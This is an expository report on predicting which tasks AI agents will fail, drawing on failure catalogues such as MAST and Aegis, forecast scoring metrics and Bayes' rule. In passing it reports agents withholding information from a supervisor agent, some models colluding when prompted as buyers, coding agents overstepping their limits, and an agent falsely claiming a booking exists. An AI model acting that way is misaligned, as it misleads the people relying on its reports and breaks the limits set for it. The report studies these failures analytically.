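# Predicting which tasks AI agents will find hard from the ways they have failed before

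## What is being predicted, and the argument that it can be

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It can open files, run programs, fill in web forms or query a database, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Agents still fail often, and researchers and developers catalogue the errors that recur. These catalogues can help developers fix agents and, less obviously, predict where agents will fail. If an agent keeps going wrong in the same ways on the same kinds of tasks, someone with a list of new tasks should be able to mark, before the agent starts, the ones it will probably get wrong.

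Suppose a software firm has used one agent for a year. It has logs of about 2,000 past attempts, each marked as a success or failure, and a backlog of 200 new tasks, mostly bug fixes and library upgrades, with a few database migrations and some chores in the firm's web tools. It wants to know which of the 200 the agent will probably fail. The firm could find out by running the agent on every task, but a failed migration might destroy the database. It would also need several attempts per task, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimates that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while its own method of estimating difficulty in advance would use about 4 million.

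### Agents, runs and failure rates

A model needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and prompts and runs the loop of acting and reading results. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and scaffold together as the agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects that uses automated tests to check solutions. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. If the firm changes its scaffold, its old logs are therefore records of a different agent.

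A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, with a step-by-step record. Whether it succeeds depends on the state of things at the end and has little to do with the agent's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The check that decides whether a run succeeded can also be faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because an earlier audit had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. The firm's logs will contain some failures caused by broken tasks, and these will affect any forecast built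 on the logs.

The failure rate is the share of runs that fail, for a stated agent and a stated set of tasks. The set can be a single task: an agent that fails it in three runs out of ten has a failure rate of 0.3 there. For $N$ tasks with $m$ runs each, where the agent succeeds $c_t$ times on task $t$, the failure rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{c_t}{m}\right).$$

An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several causes, including vague instructions, tool errors, slow outside services and the randomness with which a model picks its next token. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, half of them at the setting that should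 make a model's choices deterministic. Scores still varied at that setting, because rounding in the hardware and the grouping of requests on a server slightly alter the calculation. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Each later step builds on the text so far, so a small early difference can lead to a different strategy.

Results from one agent in that study, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, show how much success depends on the task and how much on chance. On an average single attempt, the agent solved 34.4% of the tasks. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% all five times. If the task alone determined the outcome, all three figures would be 34.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would solve about 88% at least once and about 0.5% every time. The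 agent's results fall between these extremes. Its success rate varies a great deal from task to task, which is what a forecast needs, but on many tasks the outcome of a given run still depends on chance.

A single logged success is weak evidence that an agent will reliably succeed at a task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found both passes and failures in 22% to 41% of agent–task pairs across five collections of runs. This share rises with the number of runs per pair. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will show both outcomes 18% of the time in two runs, and about 65% of the time in ten.

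### Four questions about failure

A firm that asks whether its agent will fail may mean any of four things.

A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solves, measures how good the agent is on average. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this average does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, two agents might each fail about 60 of 200 tasks, one because it fails the same 60 every time and the other because it has a 30% chance of failing any given task. Their averages would match, but a list of risky tasks would be useful only for the first.

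Predicting which tasks an agent will find hard requires a separate estimate for each task. Past failures might help with these estimates, which are the subject of the rest of this report. *PredictaBoard* (2025) calls a predictor of this kind an "anticipative assessor" because it estimates success before the model has seen the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) credits Zhou and colleagues with the term "predictable AI" and with the view that, where stakes are high, being able to anticipate success on each task matters more than a higher average that nobody can predict.

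The firm may also have a run in progress and want to know whether to stop it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent solved one in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A forecast that puts their risks of failure at 0.1 and 0.9 is about as good as a forecast about tasks can get, but it can't identify the one run of the easier task that failed.

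Finally, the firm may care how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the expected severity when it does. A migration that the agent fails one time in fifty can be riskier than a bug fix it fails half the time, because a failed migration may wipe the customer records, while a failed bug fix may take up ten minutes of a reviewer's time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. A forecast of difficulty does not estimate severity, and it gives only a rough estimate of the probability that an agent breaks a rule, since the agent can break one while still completing the task.

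### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be good in one respect and bad in another, so researchers score it in several ways. Take five tasks from the firm's backlog and two forecasts, P and Q, each of which gives a probability of failure. The firm then runs the agent ten times on each task. (The figures are invented.)

| Task | Forecast P | Forecast Q | First run | Failures in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
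| Migrate the customer database | 0.90 | 0.30 | failed | 9 |
| Fix a time-zone bug | 0.70 | 0.20 | succeeded | 4 |
| Upgrade the payment library | 0.50 | 0.25 | failed | 7 |
| Add an export button | 0.30 | 0.15 | succeeded | 2 |
| Correct an error message | 0.10 | 0.10 | succeeded | 1 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a forecast assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The first runs contain two failures and three successes, which makes six pairs. P orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Its one error is giving the payment library, which failed, a risk of 0.50 and the time-zone bug, which succeeded, a risk of 0.70. Q orders all six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

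AUROC can mislead when runs from many agents are pooled, because a forecast can score well just by separating strong agents from weak ones. Krsteski and Meyer pooled results from nearly 500 agents, assigned every task the same difficulty, and still got an AUROC of 0.715. With a single agent, as in the firm's case, the same method scores exactly 0.5.

Rank correlation compares the predicted order of the tasks, from hardest to easiest, with the observed order. The usual version is Spearman's, which for $n$ tasks without ties is

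$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between a task's predicted and observed positions. Ten runs put the payment library second and the time-zone bug third. P has those two the wrong way round, so two tasks are each one place out and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Q has the order exactly right and scores 1. A value of 0 means that the two orders have nothing to do with each other.

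Both measures depend only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecast is well calibrated, about 30% of the runs it gives a risk of 0.3 should fail. Q is poorly calibrated. It gave the database migration a risk of 0.30, but the migration failed nine times in ten. Across the five tasks, Q's predictions differ from the observed failure rates by 0.26 on average, and P's by 0.12. Of the 50 runs, 23 failed, while Q's predictions imply 10 failures and P's imply 25.

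So Q ranks the tasks perfectly but gets the probabilities wrong. Q is the better forecast if the firm plans to give its engineers the two riskiest tasks. But if the firm lets the agent attempt any task with a risk under 40%, using Q would mean letting it attempt all five, including the migration. A forecast of 0.46 for every task has the opposite fault, because it would get the total exactly right but be useless for choosing among the tasks. Some papers report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), which penalises both faults. Lower scores are better, and on the first runs P scores 0.17 and Q scores 0.225.

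Calibration can improve without better ranking in real agents too. Rabanser and colleagues had agents built on 15 models rate their own confidence after finishing each task. In recent models, that confidence matches the actual success rate noticeably better than it did in earlier ones. But on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, it has not become any more useful for distinguishing successes from failures. Because the agents rate their confidence only after a run, these ratings could not help the firm sort 200 untried tasks.

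### The argument in four premises

The case for forecasting from past failures needs four things to be true.

1. Failures recur in recognisable kinds.
2. Those kinds go with features of tasks.
3. Someone can read those features before a run.
4. The link holds for new tasks and for later agents.

Suppose the firm's logs show that the agent repeatedly changes a function and forgets the other places in the code that rely on it. If that error occurs mainly in work on widely shared code, and the ticket makes clear which code is involved, the firm can flag such tickets in the backlog and expect the agent to fail on them more often. Any such forecast needs both premise 3 and premise 4. Some sort of forecast could still be possible without premise 1, since Ge and colleagues predict failures from the text of a task and the material around it without sorting errors into kinds. But the firm would then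 have no reason to consult a catalogue of errors.

Premise 1 would fail if two people reading the same logs filed the same failures under different headings, or if most errors in each new month of logs fitted no existing heading. There is some evidence of recurrence. On the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across the models they tested. But that result partly reflects their method, because they chose four kinds of breach beforehand and had a language model sort the failures into them.

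Premise 2 would be undermined if the forgotten-dependency error were as common in work on isolated code as in work on shared code. A cruder version of the premise, that overall failure rates vary with some feature of the task, looks safe. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed runs from a benchmark that had already sorted its 134 tasks into three tiers of difficulty, and failure rates rose from 0.313 to 0.710 to 0.962 across the tiers. But the tiers reflect only overall difficulty, so they can't be used to predict which error will occur.

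Premise 3 needs scrutiny because some useful features are known only in hindsight. For instance, nobody knows for certain how many files a fix must touch until someone has written it. Ge and colleagues measured how much such hindsight improves prediction on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.786 from the problem statement alone, 0.797 when they added the state of the code, and 0.845 when they also added the grading tests and a reference solution. A firm with a new backlog has no reference solutions, so it should compare the two lower figures with 0.718, the score from knowing only each agent's average. The premise would be refuted if the gain over that baseline vanished when the predictor used only information available in advance.

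Premise 4 claims that a forecast can carry over to different kinds of work and to new models, and either claim could be false on its own. Krsteski and Meyer tested the first claim across 17 benchmarks. Their predictor's rank correlation was 0.399 when it had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the whole benchmark was new to it. On the second claim, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two open models on the same 500 programming tasks and found that their task-by-task success rates correlated at 0.863, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. That is encouraging for a firm about to switch models, but the study covered only two models, from different families, on one benchmark, and did not test whether a much stronger successor would fail on the same tasks.

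## Failure patterns and the catalogues that record them

A failure pattern is a kind of error that recurs across runs. Catalogues define these patterns and usually count how often each one occurs. Their entries describe what went wrong during a run, but a forecast must use information the firm has before the run starts.

### Symptom, mechanism and condition

Suppose the firm's agent reports that it has finished upgrading the payment library, but the mobile app still uses the old version. The symptom is that the agent stopped early. The mechanism, visible in the log, is that the instruction to include the mobile app had dropped out of the text the model was working from by the time the agent had updated the website. The condition in the task that brought out the error is a constraint stated once and needed much later. The ticket mentioned the mobile app only in its first line, and the agent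 needed that line eighty steps later.

Before a run, the firm can read only the condition. It can search its backlog for long jobs with a requirement that appears once, but not for tickets on which the agent will stop early, because that is what it is trying to predict.

One symptom can also have several mechanisms. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. If the firm files all three under "tool failure", it will lump together problems that probably arise on different tasks.

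It is easy to misjudge which conditions cause an agent to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, for a version of the word game Wordle with a daily word. ChatDev wrote a program that used a small fixed list of words. The vagueness of the request seemed the likely cause, so the researchers asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank. ChatDev still used a fixed list, and it introduced new bugs. Vagueness did not explain this failure, though one case can't show that vague requests are harmless.

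### How researchers built MAST

Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers systems in which several agents work on one task, often in roles such as programmer and tester. The figures below come from the April 2025 version of the paper.

The researchers first collected more than 150 runs from five systems, at least 30 from each. They chose tasks that each system was meant to handle and avoided artificially hard ones. The records averaged over 15,000 lines of text.

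They then read the records without a fixed list of errors, a method called open coding. Annotators attached a short label to each problem they noticed, compared new labels with earlier ones, and continued until they learned nothing new from further runs. This took each annotator more than 20 hours. They grouped the labels into a draft catalogue.

Next they tested whether different people would apply the draft in the same way. Three annotators independently marked each pattern as present or absent in the same five runs, and agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. They rewrote definitions, and split, merged, added or removed patterns, until they agreed on those runs. On five new runs their kappa was 0.92, and on another five it was 0.84. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 equals the average of the last two rounds.

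Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Take an invented example in which two annotators read 100 runs. Each marks a rare pattern in five runs, but only two of those runs are the same. They agree on 94 runs, mostly because both left the pattern unmarked. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. If each had marked the pattern in 50 runs and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

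Real labels show the same effect. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, one language model's agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and about zero for two others. The paper attributes the low values partly to how rare those violations are. A single agreement figure for a whole catalogue can therefore hide inconsistent labelling of rare patterns.

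The MAST annotators had also written and argued over the definitions they were testing, so outsiders might agree less. The researchers did test the finished catalogue on two systems they had not used to develop it, and agreement on those was 0.79.

Finally, they had OpenAI's o1 model label the rest of their collection of more than 200 runs. Given only the definitions, o1 matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.58, which rose to 0.77 when examples were added. It found 77% of the patterns the humans had marked, and the humans had not marked about one in six of the patterns it reported. This test used only the five runs from the last round of human labelling. With 14 patterns, that is 70 yes-or-no decisions, which is weak evidence that the labels on all the other runs are reliable.

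The finished catalogue has 14 patterns in three groups. The percentages are shares of all recorded errors, so they do not give the chance that a run will fail.

| Group | Pattern | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (41.77%) | Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 0.50% |
| | Repeating steps | 17.14% |
| | Losing conversation history | 3.33% |
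| | Not recognising when the task is complete | 9.82% |
| Misalignment between agents (36.94%) | Resetting the conversation | 2.33% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.65% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.15% |
| | Withholding information | 1.66% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.98% |
| Task verification (21.30%) | Stopping too early | 7.82% |
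| | Checking too little or not at all | 6.82% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 6.66% |

This list mixes symptoms and mechanisms. Repeating steps and stopping too early are symptoms, while losing conversation history is a mechanism that could cause either. None of the 14 patterns describes a condition in the task. The heading of the first group comes closest, because it covers ambiguous prompts as well as poor system design, but the patterns under it all describe what the agents then did.

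The shares are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. They are consistent with a total of 601 recorded errors, which would make "ignoring another agent's input" a single case. Another diagram in the same version puts verification errors at 31.41% instead of 21.30%, and its shares are consistent with a total of only 191 errors. The figures changed again in a later revision. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking work as agents hand it over, leaves out the frequencies of individual patterns for that reason. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the April 2025 shares, so it helps to check which version a quoted MAST percentage came from.

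### Which error gets the label

A failed run usually contains several errors. MAST's annotators mark every pattern they find, but other researchers record only one error per run, and they choose it by different rules.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs by single agents working on airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. They broke each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring slips that the agent corrected without affecting the result. For example, to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option, an agent must retrieve the customer's profile, find the reservation, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. The researchers split that last subtask in two, because an agent can misjudge whether the airline's rules allow a change or make an allowed change incorrectly.

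Song and colleagues argue that one label for a whole task is too coarse. The label "incorrect information retrieval", for example, could mean that the agent misread a reply, never fetched a record or misunderstood the request. Their six failure patterns fall under three headings: exploration failures, in which the agent doesn't gather the information it needs; exploitation failures, in which it misuses information it has; and resource exhaustion, in which it runs out of turns or tokens.

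Labelling by subtask makes a catalogue more useful to a forecaster. In every area except file handling, some subtasks appeared in more than 70% of tasks. If an agent often misjudges whether a booking can be changed, new requests that require this judgement may also be hard for it. However, Song and colleagues derived the subtasks from the tool calls in the benchmarks' expected solutions, while the firm would have to infer them from a ticket.

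Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, look instead for the decisive error, the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. They point out that capable agents often repair early mistakes, so the first anomaly may be harmless. Their tool, AgentScope, turns the record of a run into a graph showing the purpose, reasoning and action at each step. It then uses a language model to check separately for each of ten patterns, such as an action that doesn't fit the reasoning before it. Four of the patterns concern reasoning, three concern control flow (such as looping or stopping early) and three concern actions. AgentScope collects all the candidate errors before choosing the decisive one.

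To test this, Bi and colleagues planted known errors in runs that had originally succeeded. AgentScope's accuracy on these runs ranged from 28.38% to 54.13%, while GPT-5.1 reached only 18.15% when it attributed failures on its own. o1 was 94% accurate on MAST labels, but its task was easier because it answered yes or no for each pattern, and the right answer was usually no. If the firm wants a language model to name the one error that made each run fail, the lower figures are a better guide to the accuracy it can expect.

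### Where the failures come from

Li and colleagues built their catalogue from written reports of failures. They drew 397 records from research papers and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Each episode describes a single fault, so one bug report can yield several episodes. The catalogue lists 65 types of failure. For each GitHub episode, it also records whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, at what stage of the work the fault arose, and which capability was involved.

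Failures of outside services and tools make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the records from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub episodes and 8.1% of the records from papers. Li and colleagues warn that these differences may partly reflect what people notice and report. A developer whose agent can't reach a service has an error message to post, whereas a bad plan may leave no such obvious evidence.

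They attribute 47.5% of the GitHub episodes mainly to causes outside the agent, which limits what the firm could learn from its tickets. The firm can't learn from a ticket that a payment service will be down on Thursday, but it may learn that the job depends on the payment service, and it can record that condition.

Li and colleagues also compared their types with MAST's. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the records from papers belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. This is unsurprising, since MAST focuses on how agents work together and has finer categories in that area.

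In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and cannot see each other's files. They derived 20 failure patterns from more than 2,500 runs and grouped them under finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. They argue that earlier catalogues such as MAST overlook problems like misrepresentation and leaks because they focus on cooperating agents. MAST does lack entries for collusion and for leaking a client's private information.

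In one of the patterns Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, agents tended to contact another agent only when the task description included what that agent held, even though a directory of agents was always available. The firm could check a task's wording for this before running it. The firm would also know the team size in advance, and lead agents in larger teams more often submitted their work before everyone they had contacted had replied. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated labelling, and they claim only that these failures occur, without estimating how often they occur in different set-ups.

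### One failed run under two catalogues

Cemri and colleagues describe a run in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning that the app required a phone number. After more failed logins, the task failed.

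MAST's label for this failure is "withholding information", which places the error in the phone agent's reply to the supervisor after the first rejected login. Cemri and colleagues add that the supervisor should have asked for clarification, and failing to ask is another MAST pattern.

Song and colleagues designed Aegis for single agents and did not label this run, but their rule would place the error earlier, at the login, which was the first subtask to fail. The phone agent had already read what the username should be and then used something else, so this looks like an exploitation failure. But neither agent had retrieved the phone number, so another careful person using the same catalogue and rule could call it an exploration failure.

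The labels lead to different repairs. A developer who follows MAST would make the agents share what they learn, while one who follows Aegis would make sure the phone agent has the right username before it logs in. Neither label records that the task supplied an email address where the app required a phone number. Someone with the task and the app's documentation could have spotted this mismatch before the run.

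### How far the kinds recur

Premise 1 requires failures to recur in recognisable kinds. The broad categories recur fairly consistently across agents. Exploration failures made up 30%, 27% and 29% of all failures for the three models in Aegis, though all three came from OpenAI. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested models from three companies and found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

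Other patterns depend much more on the agent. When Shekkizhar and colleagues prompted buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. In the MAST runs, AppWorld's agents tended to stop early, while those in another system, OpenManus, tended to repeat steps. The systems worked on different tasks, so these counts don't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the tasks. The firm can use the categories in a published catalogue, but it should not expect its own errors to occur in the same proportions.

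A failure pattern can also appear in a run that succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to runs on IT operations, found incorrect checking in many successful runs, though in far more of the failed ones. If the firm labels only failed runs, it will not know which errors its agent can usually make and still complete the task.

Agreement between annotators is the weaker part of the case for premise 1. Li and colleagues had a second annotator label the failures without seeing the original labels. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 on the GitHub episodes and 0.72 on the records from papers, after a pilot in which agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. They also inspected 50 episodes individually to decide whether each failure fits MAST, and the verdict matched the one implied by their general mapping in only 36.

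People find it somewhat easier to identify which agent caused a failure than the step where it began. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers labelled both for each failure. Before discussing their answers, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure related to kappa) of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. Disagreement about the step is a problem for any catalogue that labels the first or the decisive error, since annotators who choose different steps may be describing different mistakes.

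Experts can disagree even more sharply. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, agreement among four experts was only 0.398 on one of the four dimensions they labelled, while an automated judge's agreement with their majority vote was 0.707. The paper attributes this to experts setting different thresholds, which a vote evens out. If a firm had only one engineer label its logs, the labels would reflect that engineer's threshold.

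The wording of a definition can matter more than the choice of labeller. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined labels from a language model that had counted an agent as hallucinating even when it was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three new models labelled the same material. Their agreement with the original labels (kappa) was 0.65 to 0.72 when they counted any mention of a false claim, as the original judge had, but only 0.36 to 0.41 when they counted just the false claims that the agent itself asserted. The new models agreed well with one another, but there were no human labels yet to check them against.

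Premise 1 is therefore reasonably safe for a few broad categories with written definitions, but less reliable for fine distinctions or for identifying the exact step where a run went wrong. Even a consistent label may cover too few cases to be informative, and some failures will fit no existing category. The firm would do best to have two engineers independently label a sample of its 2,000 logs and note the relevant condition in the ticket separately from the error. The engineers might disagree about whether the unfinished library upgrade was a case of stopping early or losing an instruction, but both could record that the ticket mentioned the mobile app only once.

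## From a catalogue to a failure rate for a kind of task

Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm's engineers label 1,000 of their 2,000 logs. The agent failed in 300 of the labelled runs, and in 120 of those failures it had forgotten a constraint from the ticket. A catalogue would list this as "forgotten constraint, 40% of failures". A developer can use that entry to decide what to repair first, but not to identify risky tickets in the backlog, because it gives the share of failures that show a pattern. A forecast needs the share of tasks of a given kind that fail, and calculating that requires counting the successful runs too.

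So the engineers go back to the tickets. For every run, successful or not, they note whether the ticket states a constraint that the agent won't need until much later in the job.

| Ticket | Failed runs | Successful runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a constraint needed much later | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Has no such constraint | 175 | 575 | 23% |
| All tickets | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The firm can now predict that the agent will fail on about half of untried tickets with a late constraint and a little under a quarter of those without one. Failure counts alone would have wrongly suggested that tickets without a late constraint were harder. The agent failed on more of them (175, against 125 with a late constraint) only because it had worked on three times as many.

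MAST's percentages have the same limitation. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) similarly complain that someone who knows how a system is organised can't tell from MAST which of the 14 patterns it will show. Before testing five ways of organising agents on 100 prediction-market questions, they wrote down how they expected each to affect the forecasts' calibration and how well the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Three of the five predictions were right, but the sample was too small to establish differences between individual designs. They varied only the design, so their results don't give failure rates for kinds of task.

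### The conversion, step by step

The engineers' work amounts to a procedure that they could repeat for any entry in a catalogue.

1. **Pattern.** Choose an error with a written definition. Here, the agent breaks a constraint stated in the ticket.
2. **Condition.** Propose what it is about the work that brings the error out, such as a long gap between reading an instruction and needing it.
3. **Task feature.** Turn the condition into a question that an engineer can answer from the ticket alone: "Does it state a constraint that the agent will need only in a later stage of the job?"
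4. **Labels.** Answer the question for every logged task, including those the agent completed.
5. **Two failure rates.** Calculate the failure rate for tasks with the feature and for tasks without it.
6. **Forecast.** Give each new task the rate for its group.

In step 4, the engineers should not know how each run ended. Someone who knows that a run failed may look harder for a late constraint in the ticket, and that alone could create a gap between the two rates.

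If 40 of the 200 tickets in the backlog have a late constraint, the firm would expect about 20 failures among those 40 and 37 among the other 160. The forecast is still crude. Its AUROC is 0.62 on the same 1,000 runs that produced it, where guessing scores 0.5. A late constraint more than doubles the failure rate, but 175 of the 300 failures happened on tickets without one.

The engineers should also check whether the pattern they started from explains the gap in failure rates. Suppose 80 of the 120 forgotten constraints occurred on tickets with a late constraint. That means the agent forgot a constraint in 32% of runs on those tickets and in about 5% of runs on the others. The agent failed in other ways in 18% of runs in each group, so forgotten constraints account for the whole gap.

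Now suppose that only 30 of the 120 cases of forgetting had occurred on tickets with a late constraint. The agent would have forgotten constraints equally often on tickets with and without one, at 12%. The feature would still predict failure, but for another reason, perhaps that tickets with late constraints also tend to be long. If a developer fixed the forgetting, those tickets would still fail more often than the rest.

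### Why a common pattern can be a poor predictor

Bayes' rule connects the share of failures that have a feature, which a catalogue might record, to the failure rate of tasks that have it:

$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{feature}) = \frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{feature})}.$$

Late constraints appear in 125 of the 300 failures (0.417) and in 25% of all runs, and 30% of all runs fail. The failure rate for runs with late constraints is therefore 0.417 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.50, as in the table.

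A list of failures doesn't show how many tasks of each kind the agent attempted, so it can't give a failure rate by itself. Suppose an agent failed 300 of the 1,000 tickets in a backlog, and 80% of those failures came from tickets that required changes to existing tests. If 80% of all the tickets required such changes, the agent failed 240 of 800, or 30%, the same rate as for the whole backlog. Database migrations might account for only 15 of the 300 failures, but if the agent attempted only 20 migrations, it failed 75% of them. The migrations would therefore matter much more to a forecaster, even though a developer would sensibly fix the more common error first.

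The same rule works with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. Seeing a feature multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the feature's frequency in failed runs to its frequency in successful runs. A ratio of 1 means the feature carries no information about failure. The rule also works for an error seen during a run, so anyone who has labelled both failed and successful runs can test whether a pattern is associated with failure.

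### Patterns in failed and successful IT investigations

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, made this comparison with MAST. They annotated 310 runs by three models on ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent investigates a fault in a computer system and names its cause. On average, Gemini-3-Flash identified 75.5% of the true causes, Kimi-K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash showed an average of 2.6 different failure patterns, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

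An appendix to *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, published in January 2026, gives frequencies for the same three models. The last two columns below follow from these frequencies by Bayes' rule. The models actually failed at very different rates, so to make the rows comparable, the final column assumes that 30% of runs fail, as in the firm's logs.

| Pattern and model | In failed runs | In successful runs | Ratio | Chance of failure if it appears |
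|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect checking, Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% | 4.7 | 67% |
| Incorrect checking, Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% | 1.9 | 45% |
| Incorrect checking, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 1.9 | 45% |
| Repeating steps, Gemini-3-Flash | 59% | 71% | 0.8 | 26% |

Repeating steps was the most common pattern for all three models, so it would rank first in a catalogue of failures. Yet Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps more often when it succeeded, and Sebin and colleagues found repetition in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. They suggest that an investigator often needs to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. That explanation may be too generous, because *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that agents repeating a tool call were usually retrying a failed one without correcting it. Repetition may have wasted effort without determining whether a run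 succeeded.

Incorrect checking was associated with failure in all three models, but much more strongly in Gemini-3-Flash than in the other two. GPT-OSS-120B checked incorrectly in nearly every failed run but also in half of its successful ones, so the error is a weaker predictor of failure for that model.

Sebin and colleagues sort patterns into "fatal" and "non-fatal", but their sorting changes within the paper. They first name incorrect checking as the most prominent fatal pattern, along with not recognising when the task is complete and acting against the agent's own reasoning. In their closing list, incorrect checking and acting against the agent's own reasoning are non-fatal. Not recognising completion is still fatal, and so are stopping too early, losing conversation history, drifting from the task and failing to ask for clarification. How often a pattern occurs in failed and in successful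 runs is more informative than either label, because a pattern can be much more common in failures even though many runs with it still succeed.

The two publications should count as one piece of evidence because they share authors and models, and their run counts match. The January experiments ran each model three times on each of 35 incidents, for a total of 105 runs per model. Sebin and colleagues annotated the same number of runs for two of their three models.

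Part of the link between incorrect checking and failure may also come from how people apply the label, because an agent that confirms a wrong diagnosis has, almost by definition, checked badly. To use this finding on its backlog, the firm would have to look for a condition that makes checking hard, such as the lack of a test the agent can run, and compare failure rates with and without it.

### Comparisons from other kinds of work

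*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) found that in successful programming runs, agents tended to do a substantive check after their last change and before declaring the task done. In failed runs, agents often relied on superficial tests that didn't reproduce the original bug. On customer-service tasks, successful agents established the relevant facts before taking an action they couldn't undo.

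*Gym-Anything* (2026), which studied agents operating ordinary software, used a language model to label 15 patterns in passed and failed runs. Agents abandoned the graphical interface for another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones. They saved or exported their work in 52% of passed runs and 33% of failed ones, but a missing final save may only show that the agent had already gone wrong.

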